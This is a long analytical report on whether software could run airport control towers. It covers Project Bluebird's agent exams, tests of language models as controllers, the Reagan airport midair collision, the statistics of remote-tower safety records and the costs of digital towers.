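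Instructors can test whether controllers still look for conflicts when the software gives no alert by staging a conflict in a simulator and suppressing the alert. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags to check whether screeners notice them. A tower could not safely put a false aircraft on a live display, because the controller might tell a real one to abandon its landing. If a group of controllers caught 300 simulated conflicts in a row, the operator could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 1% in the same conditions.

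Controllers in a simulator expect trouble, so they will probably do better there than on a quiet night at work. Operators can reduce this difference by spacing the tests far apart in long, ordinary sessions, though that makes 300 conflicts much more expensive to collect. They can also use eye tracking during normal work to measure how often controllers scan the runway before and after they introduce the software. A decline would be an early sign of complacency that operators could detect without waiting for a conflict.

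## Whether software could control a tower without a person

Warnings and advice leave the clearance to a controller. If software issued clearances itself, nobody would check them before they reached the pilot. No system in operation anywhere made controllers' decisions for them when Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, reviewed the field. Software that ran a tower would have to do at least six things:

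| Task | Example at a small airport | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Understand radio speech | A student pilot reports a position over engine noise | A plan based on the wrong position |
| Keep a true picture | A mower without a transponder is near the runway | A clearance onto an occupied runway |
| Plan a sequence | A jet is catching up with a slow trainer | Two aircraft reaching the runway together |
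| Issue clearances | One of three similar call signs may land | The wrong pilot acting on the clearance |
| Catch wrong readbacks | A pilot told to hold short answers "crossing" | A runway incursion |
| Handle events outside any procedure | A pilot cannot hear the tower, and the runway is blocked | No prepared response |

Tracking and prediction, which establish where traffic is and where it is heading, already fail in important ways, as the untracked fire truck at LaGuardia showed. The other five tasks are difficult for different reasons.

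### Understanding pilots and answering them

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, Park and Yang (2026) tested Whisper Large-v3, OpenAI's 2023 speech recogniser, on 145 real transmissions from Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. Its word error rate was 66.84% without adaptation. Training it on 673 other transmissions from the airport cut the rate to 26.09%, and adding 288 artificial transmissions cut it to 21.88%. The last gain was partly luck, because in five repeated comparisons the artificial speech helped only three times and lowered the average rate by less than one percentage point.

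The version with the lowest word error rate preserved the full call sign in 76 of 133 transmissions (57%), fewer than the 79 preserved by the version trained only on real speech. *AIRHILT* (2025) points out that word error rate does not measure how mistakes affect pilots and controllers in critical events. Losing the word "short" from "hold short" can cause harm, while hearing "uh" as "a" does not.

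Context can make up for some of these errors. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested speech recognition at an airport without a controller. Word error rates were fairly high, but language models still identified most speakers and their intentions correctly. Tower software could match a partial call sign to the only aircraft nearby that fits, although this works less well when a flying school has several aircraft with similar call signs. Software can also ask the pilot to repeat a message, as controllers do, but a busy frequency would soon fill up if it had to do so for four calls in ten. Data link text messages would avoid the problem, but most light aircraft lack the equipment.

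*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could take the controller's side of the conversation. It used a transcript of 36 radio exchanges between the pilot of a real Cessna flight from Palo Alto, California, and ground, tower and approach controllers. Nine models received the pilot's words one message at a time and wrote the controller's replies. Another model, GPT-5.5, then scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for handling call signs but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness.

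A human expert scored 180 of the same replies more leniently, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, so the two sets of ratings are not independent. Both rated correctness lowest, which is dangerous because a pilot may trust an incorrect reply that sounds like it came from a competent controller.

Under the most heavily scripted instructions, some models' own earlier replies led them to answer "Roger" repeatedly, even when the pilot needed a handover to another facility. Replacing those replies with the real controller's words mostly fixed this, but it also made the models more likely to invent wind and pressure readings like those in the preceding exchanges.

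The models had no live traffic or weather data, which made the test harder in one respect than working in a real tower. A human controller with only a transcript could not know whether the runway was free either. The low scores therefore show that fluency is not enough to control a tower, but they do not show that a model connected to good sensors would fail. All nine models are also weaker than the best now available. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should stay out of the control loop but could draft routine messages or help with training.

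A tower might not need a language model to word its clearances, because the phrases are standard. Once a planner has chosen the instruction, a simple template can produce the sentence. That would prevent invented wind readings, but the planner would still have to choose the right instruction.

The software would then have to check the pilot's readback. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes a language-model system for this. Speech-recognition errors would often make the software challenge correct readbacks. Suppose pilots get 1% of readbacks wrong, and the recogniser gets an important word wrong in 10% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 readbacks, the software would rightly challenge up to 10 and wrongly challenge 99. Each false challenge would take only a few seconds. However, even a perfect checker would have missed the error at Haneda, where the crew's readback was correct.

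### Project Bluebird

The leading research on software that plans and issues clearances is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It covers only en-route airspace, where aircraft fly between airports, and so excludes towers. Its software controllers, called agents, work in a simulator that Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*.

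The simulator reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It can replay real traffic around a chosen sector while an agent controls the aircraft inside it. A model trained on past flights varies those aircraft's speeds and rates of climb and descent, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising exact paths. Over a week of real traffic, the model's average error in the descent rate of Boeing 737-800s was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's usual model. The simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time in simple cases, so agents that learn by trial and error can practise for thousands of hours.

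The researchers adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers to test the agents. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises before it takes three 30-minute exams that its developers have not seen. Instructors watch and grade each run, and an assessor decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each skill. It must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

The researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, to check whether instructors could grade machines fairly. The instructors agreed reasonably well overall, and at least as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

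Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, have taken the exams. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and instructors. Falcon repeatedly adjusts the planned paths of all the aircraft to find a safe and efficient combination.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
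| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The exams left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. The agents sent their instructions straight to the simulator, so no pilot could mishear them.

The assessors recorded safety failures even though they commented that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart. Trainees also have to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that would remain safe if the controller said nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another's altitude and the controller plans to stop it in time. If the radio fails first, the two may collide. A controller who clears the aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other avoids that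 risk. The assessors found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation, and one unsafe clearance, all of which would have been missed by a test that counted only close encounters.

Limited computing speed caused some of the early failures. Richard Cannon of NATS said in an interview in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning.

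*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer agent designed to simulate every proposed clearance before issuing it, with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. If any of these simulations leads to a conflict, Mallard searches for another plan. It relies on aircraft following fixed parallel lanes, which reduces the number of options to search. So far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios.

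The latest results, from November 2026, come from *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which controllers commented aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon at work. The display marked which other aircraft had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, also showed the agent's plans. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat to another because it was catching up at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". It also kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. Seeing the reasons for decisions helped controllers find such faults, so making an agent easier to understand may reduce their trust in it.

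The partners also planned to test an agent on live traffic data in 2026. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, describe a "shadow" trial in which the agent would receive the data in real time but command only simulated aircraft, so that researchers could compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The Turing Institute told them that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", and that the team would then turn to more realistic uses. In *Project Bluebird*, NATS says it aims for agents to help and potentially advise controllers. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the research to assess trainee controllers (NATS, 2026).

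### Which lessons carry over to a runway

Bluebird's testing method would work for towers. An agent could take the same exams as tower trainees, with instructors grading its technique as well as its results. Pepper and colleagues plan to add simplified airports to the simulator. They also plan to automatically generate emergencies, such as radio failures and incursions, that people now set up by hand.

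The idea of ensuring separation also carries over, and in one way it is easier to apply to a landing. A pilot without landing clearance must go around, so software can withhold clearance when it cannot confirm separation. Applying the idea strictly would slow traffic, however, because tower controllers often rely on anticipated separation, clearing an aircraft before the runway is free. If the aircraft ahead then stops on the runway and the radio fails, that clearance is no longer safe. Software that always waited for an empty runway would be safer in this situation but would cause more go-arounds.

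The agents' planning skill is harder to transfer to a tower. En-route aircraft stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, radar shows nearly all of them, and a planner has minutes to find a solution. A runway planner may have only seconds, and must allow for trucks, animals and student pilots whose movements are hard to predict.

Language models have not solved the planning problem either. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used them to keep simulated small drones apart. Models without special training were not good enough in dense, mixed traffic. Further training reduced the number of near collisions, but keeping simulated drones apart is very different from managing passenger aircraft on a runway.

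### A silent aircraft and a blocked runway

A hypothetical small airport has a 1,500-metre runway. A fire truck is parked 1,000 metres from the threshold while its crew treat a fuel leak from a disabled aircraft. A light aircraft then joins the traffic pattern with a complete electrical failure, so it has no radio or transponder. It will land at about 60 knots.

| Time to landing | What software could do | What could go wrong |
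|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Detect the aircraft on camera, stop departures and alert the fire crew | The aircraft may cover only a pixel or two |
| 2 minutes | Point a steady red light at the aircraft, meaning "give way and keep circling" | The pilot may not look at the lamp, or the camera may miss the rocking wings |
| 1 minute | Tell the fire crew to clear the runway | The crew may have hoses out or a person trapped |
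| 30 seconds | Flash the red light, meaning "do not land" | The pilot may have a failing engine and be unable to circle |

Software could handle most versions of this event with ordinary rules. The pilot would probably see the light or the truck, climb away and circle until the runway was clear. Software might react faster than a controller who was busy talking to the fire crew.

The hard case is an aircraft that cannot wait for the runway to clear. A light aircraft can often stop within a few hundred metres, so landing in front of the truck may be safer than trying to climb with a failing engine. A controller might see this and tell the fire crew to move away from the approach side and turn on every light they have. This is improvisation, because the rule is never to clear an aircraft onto a blocked runway and the controller has a reason to depart from it. No light signal means "land short",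 so the controller would also have to guess what the pilot intended.

Someone must also have the authority to set priorities. If a person is trapped, they may die if the truck moves, but the pilot may die if it stays. Software can pass on a request, but the firefighters may reasonably refuse to abandon a rescue on a machine's instruction. American rules let a pilot break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires, so the pilot may land despite a red light. Somebody will then have to explain the decision to investigators and families.

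A planner like Mallard could compare many outcomes in that minute, and a language model might suggest an option that isn't in any written procedure. Neither has been shown to do this reliably at a tower. Controllers can also get such a decision wrong, so a fair test would give the software and the controllers the same staged emergencies.

### The case for automation, and the objections

The best argument for software is that people cannot pay attention to everything for a whole shift. Before the collisions at Haneda and LaGuardia, the tower controllers had other work competing for their attention. Software does not tire, and it can watch every camera while it listens to every call. It could also act on a warning without first passing it to a distracted person.

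The case for software working without a person is strongest at airports that have no controller. Software there would not replace anyone, and it could begin by giving information without issuing clearances. A message such as "aircraft stopped on the runway" could help a pilot who would otherwise have only the shared radio frequency and the view from the cockpit. A trial would need to measure how often the software was wrong and whether pilots looked out less carefully when they had it.

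Nobody can list every emergency in advance. Supporters can reply that software does not need a perfect response to each one if it has a safe default, such as sending arrivals around and stopping departures. That default works for most unforeseen emergencies, but not for an aircraft short of fuel or power.

Rare errors are hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that software causes no more category C incursions than controllers do (about 3.3 per million operations), testers would need about 910,000 operations without such an incursion. An airport with 20,000 operations a year would take 45 years to reach that number. A simulator running 200 times faster than real time could reach it in about 12 weeks, but it would test only the situations its designers had thought of. Regulators also lack detailed standards for approving machine-learned components in air traffic control.

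When the software can't continue, a person has to take over. A controller on call could be hundreds of kilometres away and would need time to understand the traffic. If the software fails without warning, there may not be enough time. A person who watches continuously could respond faster, but the airport would then still need a controller, and one with little to do is prone to automation bias. Software could gain time by clearing the runway before it alerts the on-call controller. Staffing would remain a problem. If each controller stayed qualified at three airports, a network of 20 automated towers would need at least seven people on call at any time, though this is still fewer than the 20 needed with one controller per tower.

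**It is unclear who would be liable if a software error caused an accident.** When an FAA controller's negligence causes one, the victims can generally seek damages from the US government. After a software error, they might sue the manufacturer, the company running the tower or the airport, and each could blame another, as happened after the November 2026 ground stop. A law could require the operator to compensate victims regardless of fault and let it recover the money from its suppliers, but there would still be no person with the authority to make an exception in an emergency.

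A controller's mistake usually affects one place, but a software defect could affect every airport that uses the same program. In Britain in 2023, the main and backup flight-planning systems ran identical software and failed in the same way. On the other hand, a correction can also reach every airport at once. To limit the risk, operators could install updates at a few quiet airports first, and keep a simpler, independently written program to block any clearance onto an occupied runway.

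These replies support trials of information services at airports without controllers, followed by shadow trials at staffed towers, but not removing the last controller from an airport that has one. This is because no agent has yet passed even the basic en-route exam, which does not cover radio communication.

### Present policy and the FAA's new airspace tool

US policy is to keep controllers in charge. On 15 September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would provide information to controllers and would be "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He also distinguished the tools under consideration from the most advanced general-purpose models. His statement describes how the department intends to begin and does not legally ban automated clearances.

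The same month, the FAA launched an $875 million effort to make American airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The money pays for a 12-year contract with the company Air Space Intelligence to build an airspace-management system called SMART (Pope, 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*). The FAA plans to use the company's software in its Command Center, which balances traffic against capacity nationwide.

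Suppose a storm cuts an airport's capacity from 60 arrivals an hour to 40 for two hours. Forty flights will have to arrive later or go elsewhere. The Command Center can hold some on the ground and send others around the storm. Software can predict the shortage and compare many combinations of delays and routes, and staff have time to examine its suggestions before they act.

The Command Center manages flows of traffic, often hours ahead, while a tower controller clears individual aircraft to land or cross a runway. A poor plan from the Command Center would usually cause delays, and controllers would still keep the aircraft apart. The plan could affect safety indirectly if it sent a tower more traffic than its staff can handle. Even if the tool greatly reduced delays, that would not be evidence that software can tell whether a runway is free.

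The launch has still caused a dispute. Rose reports that critics think the tool will not solve bigger problems with air traffic control. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia was sceptical about introducing the tool at airports around Washington, but said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries.

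## How the record of remote towers compares with that of staffed towers

Software does not yet control airport traffic anywhere, but controllers have worked from camera images for more than a decade. Supporters of remote towers often treat that service as proof of safety. Whether it proves this depends on how much traffic remote towers have handled and how often things go wrong at towers with on-site controllers.

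### Incursions at staffed towers

American airports had 33.5 runway incursions per million take-offs and landings in 2023 and 29.5 in 2024, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). The rate of serious incursions, those in categories A and B, fell from 0.400 to 0.124 per million. In 2025, the total number of incursions fell by another 1%, to a little over 1,600, while serious incursions rose by 44%, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*.

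That rise is less alarming than it sounds. It started from nine events, so it amounts to about four more. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in four. The earlier fall is harder to put down to chance. AVweb's *Study Finds Runway Incursion Hotspots at U.S. Airports* gives 21 serious incursions at the 2023 peak and seven in 2024, although starting from the worst year exaggerates any improvement. (The two counts for 2024 may differ because they cover different twelve-month periods.)

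The number of minor runway incursions is a poor guide to the number of serious ones. In the United States, the two numbers moved in opposite directions in 2025. Canada had a record 639 incursions in 2024, but its high-risk events have stayed at about one a year since 2018, according to Canadian Press' *Runway safety incidents on the rise in Canada* (2026). A low number of minor incursions at a remote tower therefore does not show that serious ones will be rare there.

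Pilots' mistakes cause the most incursions overall, but AVweb's article on hotspots reports that controllers' errors played a part in most of those in categories A and B. The FAA also lists 136 places at 79 airports where taxiway layout contributes to incursions, according to AIN (2026). Installing cameras doesn't fix a confusing layout, so comparing one airport before and after a change of tower is more informative than comparing two airports.

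### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The weather was clear, and the airport had a staffed tower with windows, radar and a conflict alarm. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows how much can go wrong with controllers on site.

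The jet was approaching runway 1 when the local controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The approach to runway 33 passes over a helicopter route along the river. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was then about 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several lights in the dark. The helicopter crew replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The NTSB found that they had not positively identified the jet. Because of poor radio reception, they had also not heard the word "circling", which would have warned them that the jet was going to turn towards their route.

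The tower faced east across the river, towards where the aircraft collided. Investigators scanned the control room with lasers to reconstruct the view from the local controller's seat. Window frames and equipment would have blocked parts of that view, though the controller could move around. The supervisor was looking out of the window and saw the collision, but could not recall the traffic before it. The local controller looked out just before the impact and noticed that the helicopter was closer to the runway than usual.

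Controllers could see the aircraft's lights through the window, but it was hard to judge from them how far apart the aircraft were. A former manager at the tower told investigators that most controllers were probably not comfortable separating helicopters from aeroplanes by eye, because it was hard to tell where a helicopter was relative to its route, especially at night. Controllers left the task to pilots "99% of the time".

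The controller also had little time to look. In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller spent 60% of the time speaking or listening on the radio, and was responsible for as many as 12 aircraft. Most of the conversations were with aircraft to the south and west-southwest, while the collision happened to the southeast. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), cites research by Crutchfield and colleagues (2021) in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. A fair test of a camera tower should use figures like these as its baseline, rather than assume that a controller at a window notices everything immediately.

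One controller was handling both the runway traffic and the helicopters. Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller should normally have handled helicopters until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the two positions had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day. The NTSB concluded that a staff shortage was not the reason; three fully qualified controllers were on a break.

The local controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier and had thought about asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left and the controller did not ask. The supervisor could have ordered the split but saw no need for it. According to Homendy, neither the controllers nor the supervisor were likely to have been short of sleep, but the supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours, which had probably reduced the supervisor's alertness. Under an agreement between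 the FAA and the controllers' union, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover supervisors.

Washington is a warning for remote tower centres that plan to have one controller serve several airports. European guidance relies on a colleague taking over an airport when traffic builds up. At Washington, the handover never happened, even though colleagues were available and a supervisor was in the room. A centre would be safer with a fixed trigger for the handover, such as a maximum number of aircraft, than with a rule that depends on a busy controller asking for help.

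The conflict alarm sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, and within two seconds the controller called the helicopter to ask whether its crew had the jet in sight. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as to turn or climb, could have let either crew avoid the collision. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that alarms were common at this tower and looked the same however serious the conflict was.

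Several of the causes lay outside the tower:

| Cause or contributing factor | Where it lay | Would moving the controller have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter route close to the approach to runway 33 | FAA route design | No |
| Heavy reliance on pilots to keep clear by eye | Air traffic system | No |
| Jet not positively identified | Helicopter crew | No |
| Helicopter above the route's 200-foot maximum | Army training on altimeter errors | No |
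| No avoidance instruction from the jet's warning system at low altitude | Aircraft equipment | No |
| Too many arrivals for the airport to handle comfortably | FAA and airlines | No |
| Runway and helicopter positions combined | Tower | Only with different staffing |
| No safety alert to either crew | Tower | No, though software might prompt one |

Controllers had foreseen some of these dangers. After a near miss in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving the helicopter route, but the route did not change. In 2023, the radar facility that feeds the airport asked to cut arrivals on runway 1 from 36 an hour to 32 in good weather. A manager at the tower told investigators that district management had called the request "too political".

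The collision shows that having people on site, with a view and an alarm, is not enough to prevent a collision when the procedures around them are unsafe. It is not evidence that a remote tower would have done better.

### Where remote towers have operated

Remote towers have replaced different things at different airports, so their records answer different questions.

| Service | Since | What the airports had before |
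|---|---|---|
| Swedish centres | 2015 | Local air traffic services |
| Saarbrücken, Germany, controlled from Leipzig | 2018 | A conventional tower |
| Leesburg, Virginia | 2018, until 2023 | No tower |
| London City | 2021 | A conventional tower |
| Norway's current centre | 2022 | Local air traffic services |
| Bartow, Florida | September 2026 | A conventional tower from 1943 |
| Five planned American sites | Not yet open | No tower |

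Kenai, in Alaska, is the other American site now in service. According to AIN, the five planned sites are Winter Haven and Venice in Florida, Montgomery County Airpark in Maryland, Johnston Regional in North Carolina and Durango-La Plata County in Colorado. Some of these are far from certain. Venice's city council has not yet voted on whether to accept the grants, though a local aviation society expects the tower to be ready by about mid-2028. At Montgomery County, the local authorities must still approve the system and the FAA must complete an environmental review.

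The most useful traffic figure comes from Leesburg, where controllers handled more than 75,000 operations during the trial phase that the FAA approved in 2019, according to AIN's *FAA*. Norway's centre handles more traffic in total, perhaps 70,000 to 140,000 movements a year based on typical traffic at its 14 airports. But some of those airports receive only flight information, so their record is little help in judging how often controllers give mistaken clearances.

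Comparing the safety of remote and staffed towers requires the number of movements, the incursions by grade and cause, and every loss or corruption of the video picture. Counting accidents in the news is not enough, because minor incursions rarely make the news and an incident at a remote tower may have nothing to do with the cameras. AIN reports that Leesburg's controllers "safely managed" their traffic, but it does not give the number of incursions.

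### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a tower's true chance of some event is p per operation. The chance of seeing no such event in n operations is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The chance is exactly 5% when np is about 3. The highest rate still consistent with a clean record is therefore:

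upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 75,000 operations, the bound is 3 ÷ 75,000, or 40 per million. Controllers at conventional towers cause 3.3 category C incursions per million operations, so even if Leesburg had no such incursions, its true rate could have been about 12 times as high.

By the same figures, a clean record would do little to distinguish good towers from bad ones. A conventional tower with the usual rate of controller-caused category C incursions would have a 78% chance of having none in 75,000 operations, and a tower with ten times that rate would still have about an 8% chance.

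The table shows how long a remote tower would have to operate with a clean record to establish that it is no worse than each benchmark. It assumes 80,000 movements a year, which would be busy for a small airport.

| Benchmark | Rate per million operations | Expected in 75,000 operations | Clean operations needed | Years at 80,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incursions of all grades (2024) | 29.5 | 2.2 | 102,000 | 1.3 |
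| Category C, any cause | 12.3 | 0.9 | 244,000 | 3 |
| Category C, caused by controllers | 3.3 | 0.25 | 910,000 | 11 |
| Category B, any cause | 0.15 | 0.01 | 20 million | 250 |
| One in ten million | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 30 million | 375 |

Requiring a clean record is also unfair, because a tower exactly as safe as a conventional one would average about three controller-caused category C incursions in 910,000 operations and so would fail 95% of the time. A more realistic test would allow some incursions and check whether the rate is less than double the conventional one. Over 1.8 million operations, a tower would pass with six or fewer incursions, and a tower with the conventional rate would pass about 60% of the time.

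Combining airports' records shortens the wait. If the FAA bought all 50 systems in its request for proposals, and each handled 40,000 movements a year, they would reach 1.8 million operations in under a year and 30 million in 15 years. But combining records assumes that the sites are alike, and a clean year at 49 quiet airports could hide a problem at a busy one. A software update could also introduce a fault that the earlier record does not reflect.

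London City's record is probably more relevant to airline traffic than Leesburg's. If London City had averaged 50,000 movements a year for five years without a controller-caused category C incursion, the bound would be 12 per million, still nearly four times the conventional rate. Bartow and Kenai have not been open long enough to support any conclusion. At 80,000 movements a year, three months of service would lower the bound only to 150 per million.

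The service record shows that controllers can run real airports from screens for years. If operators' records are clean, remote towers don't cause frequent incursions, but the record cannot show that serious incursions are as rare at remote towers as at conventional ones. Evidence for that has to come from tests of individual parts of the system, such as what controllers can see and how often the picture fails.

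### A staffed tower, an understaffed one or none

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the remote tower would replace. A remote tower that replaces a fully staffed conventional tower has to be about as safe, and an upper bound 12 times higher does not show that. Bartow could provide better evidence, because the runway and much of the traffic stay the same while controllers move from windows to screens. Its operator could compare go-arounds, late detections of aircraft and corrected clearances before and after the move.

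Some towers are understaffed. A year after the collision, Reagan airport's tower was authorised to have 30 fully qualified controllers but had 25, of whom 20 were available for duty. At a small airport, a shortage may force the tower to close early. A remote centre could then be safer overall, even if its controllers saw slightly less, because it could stay open longer.

A simple calculation shows how much less safe it could afford to be. Count the risk of an operation under a conventional tower as 1. If a share c of the traffic flies while the tower is closed, at a risk of r, the average risk is:

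average risk = (1 − c) + c × r

Suppose a fifth of the traffic flies after the conventional tower closes, when the risk is twice as high. The average risk is then 1.2 times the risk during opening hours, so a remote tower that never closed could be up to 20% riskier than the open conventional tower without raising the overall risk. If the airport were only 20% riskier after closing, that margin would fall to 4%. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous the airport is without a controller. It also assumes that the remote centre has enough controllers qualified at that airport to cover the extra hours.

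At an airport that would otherwise have no tower, a remote controller can help pilots find other traffic. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision quotes Australian research from 1991, which drew on field trials by John Andrews. In those trials, telling pilots about other traffic made their search for it eight times as effective. A remote controller can often give this help without a perfect picture, by working out from radio calls where an aircraft is.

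But the same research suggests that hearing other pilots on the radio probably helps about as much as an alert from a controller. Pilots at an airport without a tower already announce their positions, so a controller would improve on that by much less than a factor of eight. The gain should be largest when a pilot forgets to call, reports the wrong position or doesn't realise that someone is on the runway.

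Pilots may also look out less for traffic when a controller has given them a clearance. One airline captain who spoke to NTSB investigators trusted the Washington tower "one hundred percent". This fits the concern but is weak evidence for it, because the captain also said they would stay alert for traffic after a warning.

Comparing today's airports would not show which effect is larger. Only about 600 of more than 5,000 American airports have towers, according to Airport Improvement, and they tend to be the busy ones. If towered airports have more collisions per airport, heavier traffic may be the reason. Comparing incursion records would not help either, because entering a runway without permission can be recorded as an incursion only where controllers give permission. Recorded incursions could rise when a tower opens, even if the airport becomes safer.

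A better study would follow the five planned American airports before and after their towers open, alongside similar airports that stay without one. Recorded aircraft tracks could show how often two aircraft come dangerously close, whether or not anyone is in a tower. Leesburg is an unusually good case because it had no tower, then a remote one, then a mobile tower with windows. Comparing tracks from the three periods would test both questions at one airport, although traffic may also have changed in those years.

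### What a digital tower costs

Bartow's project cost $6.1 million, including upgrades to the old tower, according to Airport Improvement. Florida's government paid all of it. Controllers in the old tower had to climb six storeys of outdoor stairs because the airport could not afford a lift. The new system has a 76-foot camera mast and a ground-level control room in a former military building. It needed extra electrical circuits, new underground fibre and a second air-conditioning unit for the computers.

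Ryan reports that Congress has allocated $50 million for the next group of airports. If the five planned sites used all of it, they would cost an average of $10 million each.

Conventional projects vary so much in cost that supporters and critics can each find a convenient comparison. AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Delivers $835M for Air Traffic Control Upgrades* reports $750 million for replacing eight towers and approach radar facilities, or about $94 million each. Comparing that with Bartow's $6.1 million would be misleading, because the larger sum also covers radar facilities. The same announcement included $85.5 million, or about $2.1 million per airport, for upgrades such as new windows, lifts and radios at 41 contract towers, which private companies staff for the FAA. Repairing a tower that is still sound may therefore be cheaper than installing cameras.

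The Bartow figure is what the project spent, but the accompanying claims of savings come mostly from people with an interest in selling more systems. The engineering company's vice-president says a simple building saves a "tremendous" amount on construction and maintenance, and a manager at Frequentis, the manufacturer, says the technology reduces controllers' workload and stress. Neither gives a measurement. CAPA's *ATC*, an analysis by an aviation research company, says airports in Sweden, Norway and Italy are already making identifiable savings. It repeats many of the Reason Foundation's observations, so it should not count as independent support for them.

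Over a tower's lifetime, staff probably cost more than the building. Suppose an airport employs ten controllers, about as many as the Swedish centres use for each airport, at $150,000 a year each including benefits and training. Their cost would exceed the price of Bartow's system in just over four years. A digital tower with the same number of controllers saves nothing on staff, and it adds cameras and computers that wear out. If the equipment lasted ten years, an airport would have to buy it about eight times in the 83 years that Bartow's old tower has stood.

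Larger savings require airports to share staff, and the evidence for such savings is modest so far. Norway's centre reduced its staff per airport by only about 9% as it grew. Bartow's control room is also due to serve Winter Haven, seven nautical miles away, but the Frequentis manager says each airport will need its own controllers. Sharing the building and equipment would still save money, but less than sharing staff would.

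Some benefits do not appear in a budget. A ground-level control room is easier to protect from hurricanes than a tall tower, though the camera mast still stands outside. The aviation society at Venice expects a tower to reduce noise for the airport's neighbours and improve safety, but a conventional tower could do the same because these benefits come from having a controller.

### The case from the Reason Foundation and from controllers

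Reason Foundation argues that the FAA should build a centre for several small airports and approve equipment from more than one manufacturer. It expects this to ease the shortage of controllers, partly because a centre could be in a city where controllers want to live. The foundation says this would use controllers more productively, though it would not reduce the national demand for them. FLYING's *Coalition Pushes for Remote and Digital Air Traffic Control Towers* describes an industry campaign that makes a similar case and attributes the country's late start to the FAA's slow work on standards.

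The argument about location is plausible, since a remote airport can struggle to recruit even one qualified controller. The foundation calls the technology "proven", but it has been shown only to work, not to be as safe as a conventional tower. The foundation's comparison with Europe also omits that many of Norway's flights are scheduled, while small American airports have more private and student pilots.

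Controllers' organisations have focused on two dangers: a sudden loss of the whole picture, and one controller serving several airports at once. The Washington collision strengthens their case against sharing a controller between airports, because the NTSB found that combining two positions had increased the controller's workload and reduced their awareness of the traffic. The collision gives less support to the idea that controllers are safer simply because they are on site.

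The Reason Foundation also wants each controller to handle only one airport at a time, so the remaining dispute is whether operators would keep to that rule. At Washington, the procedures called for separate positions on weekday evenings, but the supervisor described combining them as "standard". Supervisors at a centre with controllers qualified at several airports would be similarly tempted to give one controller two airports whenever someone called in sick. The Washington tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they combined the positions, so one inexpensive safeguard would be to require every centre to log and publish the hours when one person covers two airports.

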